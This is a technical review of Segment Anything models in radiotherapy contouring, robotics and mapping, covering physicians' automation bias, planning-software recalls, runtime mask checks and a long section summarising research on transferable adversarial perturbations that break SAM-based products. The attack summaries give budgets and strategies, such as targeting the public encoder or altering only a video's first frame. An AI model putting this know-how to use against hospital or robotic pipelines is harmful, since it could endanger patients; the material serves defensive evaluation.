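*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 physicians and scans of patients with bladder cancer. Algorithms transferred each target outline from one scan to a later one, using AI outlines of the bladder and rectum as a guide. Physicians then corrected the result without knowing which algorithm had produced it. The researchers focused on 13 parts of the outlines where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks to determine the correct position.

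The physicians did not fully correct the outlines, so the result depended on which algorithm they started with. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started further from the correct position was still further away after correction. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so an edge that started 10 mm from the correct position would typically end up about 7 mm from it. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left essentially all of it. The least experienced group corrected somewhat less than the others.

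A consensus of all 13 physicians' corrected outlines still contained about 62% of the original error. Adding reviewers helps most when they make different mistakes, and these physicians had all started from the same wrong outline.

The errors affected the dose, but only in small areas. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of the missed pieces of the target would have received less than 95% of the prescribed dose before correction. After correction, this fell to 23% with the same margin and 8% with a 7 mm margin. The missed pieces typically made up 1.4% of the target. Errors that change at random from session to session would also partly average out over the treatment.

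This is strong evidence that a suggested outline influences the person who corrects it, though the 70% figure comes from places chosen because the algorithms disagreed there. The physicians never drew the targets from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without a suggestion.

An older experiment found no such bias. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, four oncologists judged outlines of pelvic structures, some drawn by hand and others edited from automatic ones. They accepted 89 of 96 edited outlines and 85 of 96 manual ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the test was small, and it measured whether oncologists accepted the outlines, not how far the edges were from their correct positions.

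A more favourable explanation for light editing is that clinicians may judge an outline "good enough" and save their time for errors that affect the patient, as Arjmandi and colleagues point out. The Royal College of Radiologists similarly advises that clinicians should need to edit an outline only if the change would affect the treatment plan. The physicians in the bladder study made larger corrections to the worse outline in 119 of 169 comparisons, so they noticed many of the errors even though they didn't fully correct them.

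### Making review more reliable

The Royal College advises hospitals to test a new tool on at least 20 local cases for each type of treatment before using it. This can reveal a common fault but will often miss a rare one. If a tool fails on one patient in 50, there is a 67% chance that it will not fail on any of the 20 test cases. The Royal College therefore relies on people to inspect every outline in daily use, although software can also flag some suspicious masks without a reference mask to compare them with.

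Staff may check automatic outlines less thoroughly after the initial tests. *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring* (Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues) tracked how much four radiographers changed these outlines for more than 400 patients. For 13 of 14 structures, they edited less in routine use than during the hospital's initial tests. Within ten days of the researchers presenting the results to staff, one radiographer was making many more changes, and their average agreement with the software had fallen from 0.95 to 0.66.

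Those numbers don't show whether the extra changes improved the outlines. A hospital could find out by asking clinicians to outline a small random sample of cases before they see the software's version, then comparing the two versions by dose as well as shape. This would take staff time, and saving it is one of the main reasons hospitals buy the software.

Reviewing the finished plan adds another check, but reviewers often disagree. In *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance* (2022), three physicians reviewed head and neck plans and flagged organs they thought the plan could protect better. In 83% of these cases, only one of the three flagged the organ. A second reviewer may therefore catch a problem the first one missed, but whether a plan passes can depend on who checks it.

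### Recalls of planning software

The recall closest to this chain of errors involved RayStation, RaySearch's treatment planning program. In January 2021, the company warned customers that expanding, shrinking or combining outlines drawn by the program's deep-learning tool could produce the wrong shape. The US regulator's record, FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2023), says this could have led staff to approve an inappropriate plan. RaySearch told users to convert the outlines to another format before changing them, and later fixed the software. The record lists five affected systems in the United States.

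The original mask could have been correct, because the fault appeared when another function processed it. A reviewer who checked only that mask would not have found the problem. The tool was not a foundation segmentation model like SAM, since the recall began more than two years before Meta released SAM.

Other recalls involved different parts of the planning software. RaySearch began another in November 2025, which FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2026) lists as open. According to a related record, reproduced in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1103-2026*, the program could fail to mark a calculated dose as out of date after users changed certain regions, so staff could be looking at a dose that no longer matched the plan. Philips' Pinnacle software was recalled over a fault that could make the treated region larger or smaller than intended, according to Radiology Business' *Hundreds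 of radiation therapy systems subject to FDA recall*.

None of these recalls is known to have involved a foundation segmentation model. This is little evidence of how safe such models would be, because hospitals don't yet appear to use them routinely to plan treatment. Recalls are also better suited to faults that a manufacturer can reproduce than to one wrong outline in one patient. The Royal College holds the professional who approves an outline responsible for its clinical use, whatever the manufacturer's duties, so a hospital may record the mistake as that person's error and never report it as a software fault.

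## Attacks built from the public model that break models fine-tuned from it

An attacker can also cause errors deliberately with an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that people hardly notice but that makes a model fail. Designing one usually takes a copy of the model. If a company fine-tunes SAM on private data and keeps the result secret, an attacker can still download the public SAM and design perturbations against it, and these often defeat the company's model as well.

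Genuine copies of SAM have this weakness because it comes from ordinary training, unlike a backdoor, which is a fault that somebody plants in a checkpoint.

### Why fine-tuning keeps the weakness

Each pixel of a colour image has three values between 0 and 255. Most of the experiments below let the attacker change each value by at most 8 or 10, which is 3 or 4% of the range. Random changes of that size do little, because their effects inside the network mostly cancel. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each value so that the effects add up. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values. If a network adds them together with weights of equal size, changes that all push the total the same way move it about 28 times as far as equally large changes in random directions.

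The part of SAM worth attacking is the image encoder. Builders who adapt SAM usually keep the encoder, adjust it slightly, and train a new mask decoder. Let $E$ be the public encoder, $E'$ the fine-tuned one, and $h$ the difference between their outputs. For an image $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$:

$$\underbrace{E'(x+\delta)-E'(x)}_{\text{shift in the private features}} = \underbrace{E(x+\delta)-E(x)}_{\text{shift in the public features}} + \underbrace{h(x+\delta)-h(x)}_{\text{effect of fine-tuning}}$$

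An attacker can use the downloaded model to calculate the shift in the public features. If fine-tuning changed the encoder only a little, the last term is usually small, so an image that shifts the public features a long way also shifts the private ones. The new decoder then receives features unlike any it was trained on, so its mask is likely to be wrong even though the attacker has never seen the decoder.

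The attacker doesn't know the last term, so the attack transfers imperfectly. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) works out the mismatch for a network with many layers. Fine-tuning changes every layer slightly, and these changes multiply from one layer to the next. A 5% change per layer can grow to about 80% over 12 layers, because 1.05¹² is about 1.8. The perturbation that does most damage to the public encoder therefore differs slightly from the one that would do most damage to the private encoder.

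### Breaking a model without its training data

Xia and colleagues describe their work as the first attack on models fine-tuned from SAM that uses only the public SAM. They attacked three kinds of model: one outlines organs in abdominal CT scans, one outlines shadows in photographs, and one outlines camouflaged objects. The builders of these models had fine-tuned SAM's encoder by training small added parts, and had retrained the whole decoder. The attack needed each image it altered, but not the fine-tuned models or their training data. It changed no pixel value by more than 10.

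The attack made the CT model's masks useless, cutting their mean Dice score from 81.9 to 5.2 out of 100. The shadow model still labelled most pixels correctly, but its error rate rose from 1.4 to 12.5. This rate averages the percentages of shadow pixels and other pixels that the model mislabels, so a perfect model scores 0 and random guessing scores 50. Combining the attack with an older one raised the rate to 34.0.

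A simpler attack that made no allowance for fine-tuning left the CT model with a Dice score of 40.8. Allowing for unknown changes in the encoder was enough to lower the score to 6.3. For camouflaged objects, the simpler attack worked almost as well as the full one. On a similarity scale of 0 to 1, it lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.37, and the full attack lowered it to 0.36. Unlike CT scans, those photographs resemble the images Meta trained SAM on. Fine-tuning on images unlike SAM's training data therefore gave some protection, but only against attacks that didn't allow for fine-tuning.

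A Dice score of 5 is less dangerous in a hospital where clinicians review the outlines, because they would see at once that the mask had missed the organ. Such a failure matters more in a pipeline where nobody looks at the masks. The attack is designed to do as much damage as possible, whereas the errors that reviewers miss are small and believable, such as an edge 2 mm out of place. Making SAM draw a particular wrong shape seems to be harder. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) describes an earlier attack meant to do this, which lost most of its effect on models other than the one it was designed on.

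### Roads, and pipelines that use SAM unchanged

A weakness in the public model can survive even when builders fine-tune the whole encoder instead of only adding an adapter. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on one such model, SAM-Road, which extracts road maps from satellite images of cities. Changing each pixel value by at most 10 cut its recall, the share of real roads it finds, from 67.9% to 20.0%. The weakness presumably survived because fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly.

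The attack also reduced the accuracy of Grounded SAM, a combination of a detector and SAM that some robots use. Grounded SAM contains SAM's encoder unchanged, so an attacker already has an exact copy of that part. Mean average precision fell from 51.3 to 28.9 on SegInW, a benchmark for which the model receives no special training. The detector also sees the altered image, so some of the loss may come from worse bounding boxes.

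A comparison with an older method, Attack-SAM, supports the idea that the weakness is in the encoder. Attack-SAM designs its perturbation against the complete public model, including the decoder, and it raised the shadow model's error rate only from 1.0 to 1.4. Qin and colleagues' attack on the encoder alone raised it to 13.2. Builders had replaced the public decoder, so whatever Attack-SAM exploited there was no longer present. The two methods differ in other ways, but the simple attacks aimed only at the encoder also did far more damage than Attack-SAM.

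Qin and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 12.7% over earlier attacks. In the road test, this means recall was 20.0% under their attack and 23.0% under Xia and colleagues' method, so the newer attack is only slightly stronger. The more useful result for integrators is that the earlier attack also worked when another team ran it. Qin and colleagues tested it on the shadow task and measured an error rate of 12.0, close to the original 12.5.

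### Newer versions of SAM

Attacks designed for the original 2023 SAM work much less well on SAM 2, which handles video. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Vanish into Thin Air*. One, DarkSAM, cut the original SAM's segmentation accuracy by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. SAM 2 stores the user's prompt and the features of earlier frames, which help it find the object in an altered frame.

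Zhou and colleagues then designed an attack for SAM 2. It adds a single fixed pattern to any frame of any video, which disturbs the features of each frame and the consistency between frames. With this pattern, the smallest SAM 2 model averaged a mean IoU of about 38 out of 100 on three video datasets. SAM 2 averaged above 76 on unaltered images and videos.

The memory that protects SAM 2 can also preserve an error. Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, exploited this by steering the tracker towards other things in the scene that resemble the target. They measured tracking quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

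| Frames altered | Largest change per value | Tracking quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.836 |
| Every frame, with one pattern per video | 8 | 0.420 |
| Only the first frame | 4 | 0.076 |

Altering only the first frame did far more damage than altering every frame, even though the changes were half as large. The user marks the target in the first frame, so the model stores an error there in its memory as the definition of what to follow. For the attack that lowered quality to 0.076, the attacker used 20 frames of the video to design the perturbation. An attacker with only the first frame to work from did nearly as much damage, lowering quality to 0.131.

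The two attacks cause different errors. When only the first frame was altered, the tracker mostly reported that a visible target was missing, and the rate of this error rose from 0.4% to 65.7%. When every frame was altered, the tracker more often followed the wrong object, and the rate of that error rose from 0.7% to 10.8%. The second error may be worse for a robot despite its lower rate, because an arm can stop when it loses its target but keeps moving when it follows the wrong object.

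SAM 3's presence score, which estimates whether the named object is in the image, seems to be a more obvious weak spot. An attacker who could lower this one score would make every mask disappear. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) call the presence estimate a new and critical target for attacks.

Wang and colleagues' results show that the encoder, not the presence estimate, remains the main weakness, as it was in 2023. They prepared one fixed pattern from 100 images, which changed each pixel value by at most 8, and added it to test images from five datasets. The average precision of SAM 3's masks fell from 59.4 to 18.7 out of 100. Displacing the encoder's features contributed most to this drop. The score fell only to 57.3 when the attack targeted the presence estimate alone, and to 37.5 when it targeted the candidates' separate match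 scores. Xia and colleagues' method, which predates SAM 3 and doesn't use the presence estimate, lowered the score to 21.8 when Wang and colleagues adapted it.

SAM 3 resisted several older methods, just as SAM 2 had. DarkSAM had no effect on it, and Zhou and colleagues' attack for SAM 2 lowered the score by less than three points. A new generation of the model can thus give protection until someone designs a new attack, but a smaller update may not. When Wang and colleagues added the pattern they had prepared on SAM 3, unchanged, to images for SAM 3.1, the score fell from 45.8 to 13.7. Both versions lost about 70% of their accuracy, so an integrator that had switched to SAM 3.1 would have been no safer.

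### Defences and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tested three defences that an integrator could add without retraining the encoder. The first prompts SAM 3 for the same object in four different wordings and combines the outputs. The second retrains the layers after the encoder on a mixture of normal and altered images. The third, for video, rejects any mask that changes too abruptly from frame to frame. The table gives average precision out of 100, and the video row is for clips in which only the first frame was altered.

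| Defence | Unaltered, without defence | Unaltered, with defence | Altered, without defence | Altered, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four wordings | 59.4 | 16.6 | 18.7 | 2.0 |
| Retrained output layers | 59.4 | 60.6 | 18.7 | 20.8 |
| Rejecting unstable masks in video | 47.5 | 31.4 | 43.5 | 28.9 |

With the four wordings, the model does badly on both unaltered and altered images, and worse on altered images than it did with no defence. The gap between the two shrinks from 41 points to 15 only because performance on unaltered images falls even more. The video filter also makes masks worse on both altered and unaltered clips, although it reduces the damage the attack does from 4.0 points to 2.5.

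Retraining the output layers barely lowers the score in normal use and recovers about two points under attack. On a second score, which also counts whether the model recognises that an object is present, the retrained model did slightly worse under attack (17.2 against 20.5). A small gain is expected because the encoder is unchanged, so the later layers still receive displaced features with little usable information. Wang and colleagues also designed a new perturbation for the retrained model, but it lowered the first score only to 32.3. An attacker could still use the old one, which lowers it to 20.8, so the 32.3 doesn't show that the model is safe. It suggests that the new perturbation was not as strong as it could have been.

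Gebremedhin and colleagues combined two defenses for SAM 2. One adjusts some of the model's weights using altered images, and the other gives doubtful memories less influence. Together they raised tracking quality under the whole-video attack from 0.420 to 0.532, recovering about a quarter of what the attack had taken away. Zhou and colleagues tried removing weights from the network and also tried degrading the input images to destroy the perturbation. Both methods lowered accuracy on unaltered images and left accuracy on altered ones about as low as before.

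The remaining option is to train the encoder to withstand perturbations. Qin and colleagues cite earlier research in which models fine-tuned from a hardened model were also harder to attack, so models fine-tuned from a hardened SAM could inherit its resistance. Meta is in the best position to do this training, since it has the data and the computers. But hardening a model this way usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images, and most of Meta's users would get little in return because they will never be attacked.

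### Could someone do this to a real product?

The experiments above altered image files and fed them directly to the model. To attack a product this way, an attacker has to supply the image or change it between the camera and the software, which is harder with some products than others.

An attacker can easily supply altered images to a system that accepts pictures from strangers. Shen and colleagues studied a similar case, in which the attacker wants to hide an object but doesn't know where the user will click. They altered 200 photographs so that SAM would fail for a click anywhere inside a chosen rectangle. When they changed each pixel value by at most 8, the masks before and after the attack had a mean IoU of only 1.5 out of 100. When they changed each value by at most 2, less than 1% of the range, the mean IoU was still only 3.0. They also report that images prepared on a local copy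 of the smallest SAM worked against a real online SAM service.

Someone who uploads an altered picture to such a service mostly spoils their own result. The risk is greater when one party supplies the image and another relies on the mask, as when a claimant sends an insurer photographs of damage or a mapping company buys satellite images. The attack takes too little computation to deter anyone. Xia and colleagues needed about a third of a second per image on one graphics card, after some one-time preparation.

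Hospital scans travel over an internal network. An intruder who could alter them there might also be able to alter the outlines or the treatment plan directly, which would be simpler and could produce a more believable error. But altered scans would be harder to trace, because the resulting bad outline would look like an ordinary software error.

An attacker may also have to guess which version of SAM a product contains. Xia and colleagues tested the three sizes of the 2023 model and found that a wrong guess weakened the attack but did not stop it. Images altered against the largest model reduced its mean IoU to 2.3 out of 100 and the smallest model's to 25.3. Images altered against the smallest model transferred better, reducing the largest model's mean IoU to 15.4.

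A robot's camera is usually wired to its computer, so an attacker would have to change the scene instead of the file. This is much harder because the printer, lighting, viewing angle and camera noise would all distort a pattern that changes pixel values by only a few levels. When Wang and colleagues limited their fixed pattern to changes of 4 levels instead of 8, SAM 3's score fell only from 59.4 to 56.7. A printed pattern that lost half its strength before reaching the model would therefore probably do almost nothing. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 lowered the score to 5.8, but people are more likely to notice changes of that size.

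Perturbations designed for a single image can be much fainter, as Shen and colleagues showed with changes of 2. But the attacker needs that exact image in advance, and a live camera never takes quite the same picture twice. Researchers have fooled other kinds of vision model with printed stickers and patches, which are plainly visible and don't depend on tiny changes. The same approach might work on a product built on SAM. Results for altered files are weak evidence about whether it would, so a company that builds robots would have to test printed patterns in front of its own cameras.

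### When many products fail together

Qin and colleagues describe SAM as a single point of failure for many applications. Their experiments support part of this claim by showing that an attacker can use one public encoder to attack many different products. They altered a separate set of images for each task, so the experiments do not show that one image would break all of those products.

Gebremedhin and colleagues came closer to testing that. They took SAM 2.1 and four trackers that others had built on the same checkpoint, designed perturbations on one of the five, and gave the same altered videos to the rest. Tracking quality on the other trackers was between 0.08 and 0.19 when only the first frame was altered, and between 0.45 and 0.64 when every frame was. The attack interferes with a tracker's ability to tell the target from lookalikes. Some of these trackers have extra parts for this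 task, but those parts gave only limited protection.

Shared failures matter most when one product is supposed to check another. Suppose a laboratory runs three segmentation programs, each of which fails on 5% of images, and accepts whatever two of them agree on. If the failures are unrelated, at least two programs fail together on about 0.7% of images. If all three share an encoder and fail on the same images, the laboratory gets wrong results on 5%, the same as with one program. Their agreement would also make the wrong results look more trustworthy.

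When many organisations depend on the same algorithm or component, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. They have mostly discussed it for decisions about people. If every employer screens applicants with the same software, it may reject the same person everywhere, even though that person would have passed somewhere if employers had used different programs. Similarly, if SAM's encoder represents an object poorly, every product built on the encoder could miss that object.

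The comparison with job applicants is limited because an applicant deals with many employers, while a given box of parts normally passes one robot. A second robot with the same blind spot therefore does that box no further harm. Products built on SAM also differ in their fine-tuning, cameras, prompts and thresholds, all of which can make them fail on different inputs. And a shared encoder may be so much better than what each company could train alone that it reduces total failures, even if the remaining ones coincide.

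Attacks can't show how often such products fail together on unaltered images, because an attacker searches for failures that might almost never occur by chance. The best evidence of how often they do is Zhang and colleagues' finding that thin, branching objects stay difficult after fine-tuning. A laboratory that photographs roots or blood vessels should therefore expect two SAM-based programs to struggle with the same images.

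Checking with a second model from outside the SAM family would probably help. Xia and colleagues tested their attack only on SAM and its descendants, and Zhou and colleagues say it is unclear how well perturbations made for SAM 2 work on other segmentation models. The same image might still fool the second model, but an attacker would have to know what that model was and defeat both encoders at once.

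## Testing before release and checking masks in operation

Before release, an integrator can compare a model's masks with reference masks drawn by people. Once the product is running, new images have no reference masks, so the software has to check its own masks in other ways.

### Testing the model and testing the pipeline

A component test runs the segmentation model alone. The integrator collects images from the intended setting, has people outline the objects, and uses IoU or Dice to compare the model's masks with these reference masks. Reference masks can contain systematic errors at the edges, so Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, who developed the original SAM, also showed people an image, a prompt and a mask, and asked them to rate the mask from 1 to 10.

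The test needs to use the same kind of prompt as the finished product. In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested MedSAM, a version of SAM fine-tuned with box prompts on medical images. On artificially degraded images, its mean Dice score was 0.80 with boxes but only 0.20 with three points inside the object. A company that chose MedSAM for a click-based tool because of its box score would have a product that hardly worked.

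Prompt wording also affects accuracy. *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave SAM 3 extra descriptions of things to find in aerial images, such as buildings and roads, without changing its weights. The method includes a rule that preserves what the basic class names already find. Without this rule, mean IoU on three datasets fell from 62.8 to 43.2 out of 100. An integrator should therefore repeat its tests after changing a prompt, even if the checkpoint is the same.

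A system test runs the whole pipeline and scores the final result, such as whether the robot lifted the right object or how far a measured width was from the true one. It covers the detector's boxes, the thresholds and the programs that use the mask. It doesn't show which stage caused a failure, but engineers can investigate that with oracle substitution.

Tests of either kind must be large to detect rare failures. If 300 independent trials produce no failure, the integrator can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, since 3,000 pictures taken in good light are weak evidence of how the system will perform on a night shift.

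### Blur, noise, fog and new equipment

Researchers usually test models under difficult conditions by altering clean images with software. The objects stay in the same place, so the existing reference masks remain valid. Schiappa, Azad and colleagues (2024) tested seven models this way in *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models*, using 17 kinds of alteration at five strengths each. They found that the foundation models were vulnerable to image compression.

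Two newer studies tested systems built on SAM 3. In *ActiveSAM*, Tran and Shen (2026) gave SAM 3 a list of classes and had it assign one to each pixel. They applied four alterations at the highest strength on a standard scale, while Song and colleagues applied six, each at a single strength they chose. The table gives mean IoU out of 100.

| Condition | ActiveSAM, six datasets of everyday scenes | ROSE-SAM3, eight datasets of aerial images |
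|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.8 | 57.3 |
| Random noise | 48.5 | 52.4 |
| Motion blur | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| Fog | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| JPEG compression | 58.2 | – |
| Lower resolution | – | 55.5 |
| Shadow | – | 55.8 |
| Stripes | – | 54.2 |

Noise lowered both systems' scores the most. ROSE-SAM3 lost fewer points, but this doesn't show that it is more robust, because the images and the strength of the alterations differed. A direct comparison by Song and colleagues is also hard to interpret. They report a mean IoU of 47.9 for ActiveSAM on unaltered aerial images and 50.0 on altered ones, but don't explain why it would do better on the altered images.

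SAM 3 does appear to help with noise. CorrCLIP, a method that doesn't use SAM 3, fell from 54.8 to 16.0 in Tran and Shen's noise test. But the effect of noise on ActiveSAM varied widely between datasets. Its score fell from 97.1 to 84.2 on one set of photographs with 20 classes, and from 73.0 to 47.7 on street scenes from Cityscapes. For a company building a vehicle, the Cityscapes result is more relevant than ActiveSAM's average across datasets.

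Li and colleagues built RobustMedSAM for medical images by combining MedSAM's image encoder with a mask decoder from RobustSAM, a model trained on corrupted photographs. They then trained the decoder on medical images with artificial noise, blur and similar defects. Their main result is that RobustMedSAM reached a Dice score of 0.719 on degraded images, compared with 0.613 for the original SAM. This difference doesn't measure the effect of degradation, which lowered the original SAM's score by less than 0.01, from 0.621 on clean images.

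RobustMedSAM did better on degraded images than on clean ones, where it scored 0.620. This may be because training penalised its wrong masks only on the degraded copies. On clean breast ultrasound images it scored 0.610, well below the original SAM's 0.717. A clinic with good ultrasound equipment could therefore get worse masks by switching from SAM to RobustMedSAM.

Software alterations are a limited substitute for real changes. The fog in ROSE-SAM3's test is a uniform grey layer, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Song and colleagues did not test new sensors or new regions, and Li and colleagues say their model still needs testing on real clinical defects. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022) tested a network that predicts a mask's Dice score from the image and the mask. Its predictions were good when software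 had altered the images, but less good when the images differed naturally.

A hospital with a new scanner should test the pipeline on scans from that machine. If the hospital can scan the same test object on the old and new machines, it can also separate the scanner's effect from differences between patients.

### What a good component score can miss

Masks can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. On abdominal ultrasound, RobustMedSAM raised Dice on degraded images from the original SAM's 0.463 to 0.666. But a boundary score, which measures how much of the outline lies within two pixels of the correct one, fell from 0.133 to 0.105. The new masks would be better for finding an organ but possibly worse for measuring its width.

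A high average can also hide missing objects. To save time, ActiveSAM first processes a small version of the image and discards classes that SAM 3 rates as unlikely to be present. It later checks the remaining classes again at full resolution. Tran and Shen found that, averaged over eight benchmarks, 93.8% of the classes present in an image passed both checks. The figure was 90.6% for the rarest third of classes and 79.8% on the COCO-Stuff dataset.

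Yet the first check changed mean IoU by at most 0.34 points on any benchmark. Tran and Shen suggest SAM 3 would have outlined many of the discarded classes badly anyway. That is a good reason to use the check in a photo search tool, but in a machine that must stop for a rare object, discarding the object's class means no later stage can find it. Tran and Shen call for evaluation in the intended setting before any safety-critical use.

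Conversely, a robot with mediocre masks may be safe if it moves slowly, detects contact and stops when its pose estimate is doubtful. A system's safety depends on which errors affect its final action and what harm that action can cause, and a mask score doesn't measure either of these.

### SAM's estimate of its own accuracy

The simplest check in operation is the predicted IoU that SAM returns with each mask. Before SAM, *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) found that an earlier model's confidence in an object's class was a poor guide to the quality of the object's mask, so it added a component trained to predict the mask's IoU.

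Predicted IoU is useful for choosing between masks. *SAMRefiner* (2025) found that picking the candidate with the highest predicted IoU generally gave better results than asking SAM for a single mask. But the best of the three candidates can still be bad. To reject bad masks, an integrator needs the score to be calibrated, meaning that masks with a predicted IoU of 0.9 have a true IoU of about 0.9 on average.

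An integrator can correct a score that is consistently too high by running the model on labelled images, grouping masks with similar scores, and measuring each group's average true IoU. If masks scored between 0.85 and 0.95 have an average true IoU of 0.78, the software can report 0.78 for masks in that range. This method is called histogram binning. *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022) tested it on an older model that was overconfident at every confidence level and found that it consistently reduced the error.

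The correction may stop working when the images change. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) studied this with SAM 2 in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*. They note that a single score for a whole mask can't show which part of the outline is doubtful, so they added a component that estimates uncertainty for every pixel. They trained it on images from one video dataset and tested it on 23 others.

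Their main measure is the share of results that are either correct with low uncertainty or wrong with high uncertainty. An uncertainty estimate unrelated to accuracy would score about 50%. The basic version of their component scored 86.9% on images like its training data but only 55.4% on the 23 unfamiliar datasets. Scores on individual datasets ranged from 9.0% to 99.7%, so an integrator couldn't rely on the average for its own images.

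The researchers then trained a version called RUAC on images with altered colours and shapes. It scored 81.6% on familiar images and 63.7% on unfamiliar ones. Some of the remaining loss comes from underconfidence, because the measure also counts correct but uncertain results as failures. In a separate test, RUAC still ranked pixels fairly well by how likely they were to be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also used the uncertainty estimates to delete doubtful fragments from masks. The deletions made masks worse on 14 of the 23 datasets with the basic version and improved them on 17 with RUAC. The average changes were small, a loss of 0.28 points with the basic version and a gain of 0.09 with RUAC, but they show that automatic correction can do harm when it relies on unreliable uncertainty estimates.

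These results are only indirect evidence about SAM's own predicted IoU, because they concern an added uncertainty map. They are consistent with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that SAM was often confident about wrong regions. A sensible integrator would remeasure how well predicted IoU is calibrated for each new camera, scanner or type of object.

### Comparing several masks of the same object

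Another check is to run the model several times and see whether the masks agree. The software might move a detector's box slightly in five ways, calculate the IoU between each pair of masks, and flag the object if the average is below 0.8. This can find objects whose masks change greatly when the box changes by one pixel.

An ambiguous prompt can have several valid masks, so disagreement between masks doesn't always mean an error. Masks can also agree perfectly and still be inaccurate, for example if all five are one pixel too wide. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) notes that uncertainty measures based on several outputs can be inconsistent guides to a mask's true quality.

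Comparing masks from two different models removes some of these shared errors. It takes more computing time, and when the masks differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is right.

### Judging a mask by how well it teaches

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) introduced a check that uses images with known answers. Suppose a hospital's software has outlined the lungs in a new X-ray, and the hospital also has older X-rays with lungs outlined by experts. The check has four steps:

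1. The software treats the new mask as if it were correct.
2. It uses the new X-ray and its mask as the only example to teach a second segmentation program what to outline.
3. The second program outlines the lungs in the older X-rays.
4. The software compares these outlines with the experts' masks and takes the best Dice score as its estimate of the new mask's quality.

In symbols, if $S_k$ is the second program's mask for older image $k$ and $S_k^*$ is the expert's mask, the estimate is

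$$\hat{\rho} = \max_k \, \text{Dice}(S_k, S_k^*)$$

If the new mask leaves out half of a lung, the second program should learn to do the same and score badly on all the older images. A program trained on a good mask should do well on at least some of them. The 2017 paper concluded that this method could predict the quality of individual masks "at least to some extent".

The original method is slow because the second program has to learn from every new mask. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that one of the most accurate versions transferred the mask from the new image to each older one. Cosarinsky and colleagues say this takes too long to be practical for real-time checks.

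Their 2025 version uses models that can follow an example without further training. They tried UniverSeg, a medical segmentation model, and SAM 2. The software gives the model the new image and mask as an example, and the model outlines the same structure in the older images. The software also selects the older images that most resemble the new one, which reduces the number of comparisons. The researchers tested the method on ten medical imaging tasks.

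This kind of check can in principle detect a consistent bias that comparing masks would miss. Suppose a mask shows a round structure with a radius of 11 pixels instead of 10. If the second program copies the error exactly, its masks of similar structures in the older images will have a Dice score of about 0.90, which is also the new mask's true score. The check would miss the error if the same biased model had produced the reference masks for the older images.

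The method has other weaknesses. The second program makes its own mistakes, so a perfect mask can receive a low estimate. An image from a new scanner, even with a correct mask, may be a poor example for images from the old one. Earlier versions dealt with organs, but tumours and other lesions vary much more in shape, so training the program on a good mask of one lesion may not help it much with the next.

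### Guarantees from conformal prediction

An estimated Dice score of 0.88 is more useful if the software also reports a range for how far off the estimate might be. Conformal prediction calculates this range from past errors.

Suppose an integrator has 99 labelled images that it didn't use for training. For each one, it calculates the difference between the estimated and the true Dice score, then sorts the differences from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, it takes number $\lceil (99+1) \times 0.9 \rceil$, or the 90th. If that difference is 0.08, an estimate of 0.88 becomes a range from 0.80 to 0.96. For a new image with true score $Y$ and range $C$, the guarantee is

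$$P(Y \in C) \geq 0.9$$

This holds even if the segmentation model is poor. Poor estimates make the ranges wide, however, and a range from 0.2 to 1.0 would be correct but useless. Cosarinsky and colleagues try to keep the ranges narrow by basing them on the spread of scores across the older images, then adjusting them with a labelled calibration set, so that an easy image can receive a narrower range than a difficult one.

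*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) applies the idea to the masks themselves. The software returns a set of masks designed so that, with a chosen probability, at least one has an IoU above a chosen level. A person could pick the right mask from the set, but a robot would need a way to choose one or a movement that is safe for all of them.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which in practice means that the new images must be like a random draw from the same source as the calibration images. A new scanner, a dirty lens or a different group of patients can break this assumption. The software will still label its ranges "90%", although the true figure may be much lower, so an integrator cannot rely on the label to warn of such a change.

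Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all images. Suppose 500 of 10,000 masks show thin, branching objects. The ranges could be wrong for all 500 of these and for 500 of the other 9,500, and they would still be right for 90% of the masks. An integrator that cares about thin objects would have to calibrate and test the ranges for them separately.

### What an alarm means in practice

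Any of these checks can raise an alarm when its score falls below a threshold. Suppose a factory produces 10,000 masks a day, of which 2% are bad. A check catches 90% of the bad masks and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad masks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good masks | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All masks | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged masks, or about 27%, are bad, because there are so many more good masks to flag by mistake. The check is still valuable because only about 0.2% of the masks that pass are bad, compared with 2% of all masks.

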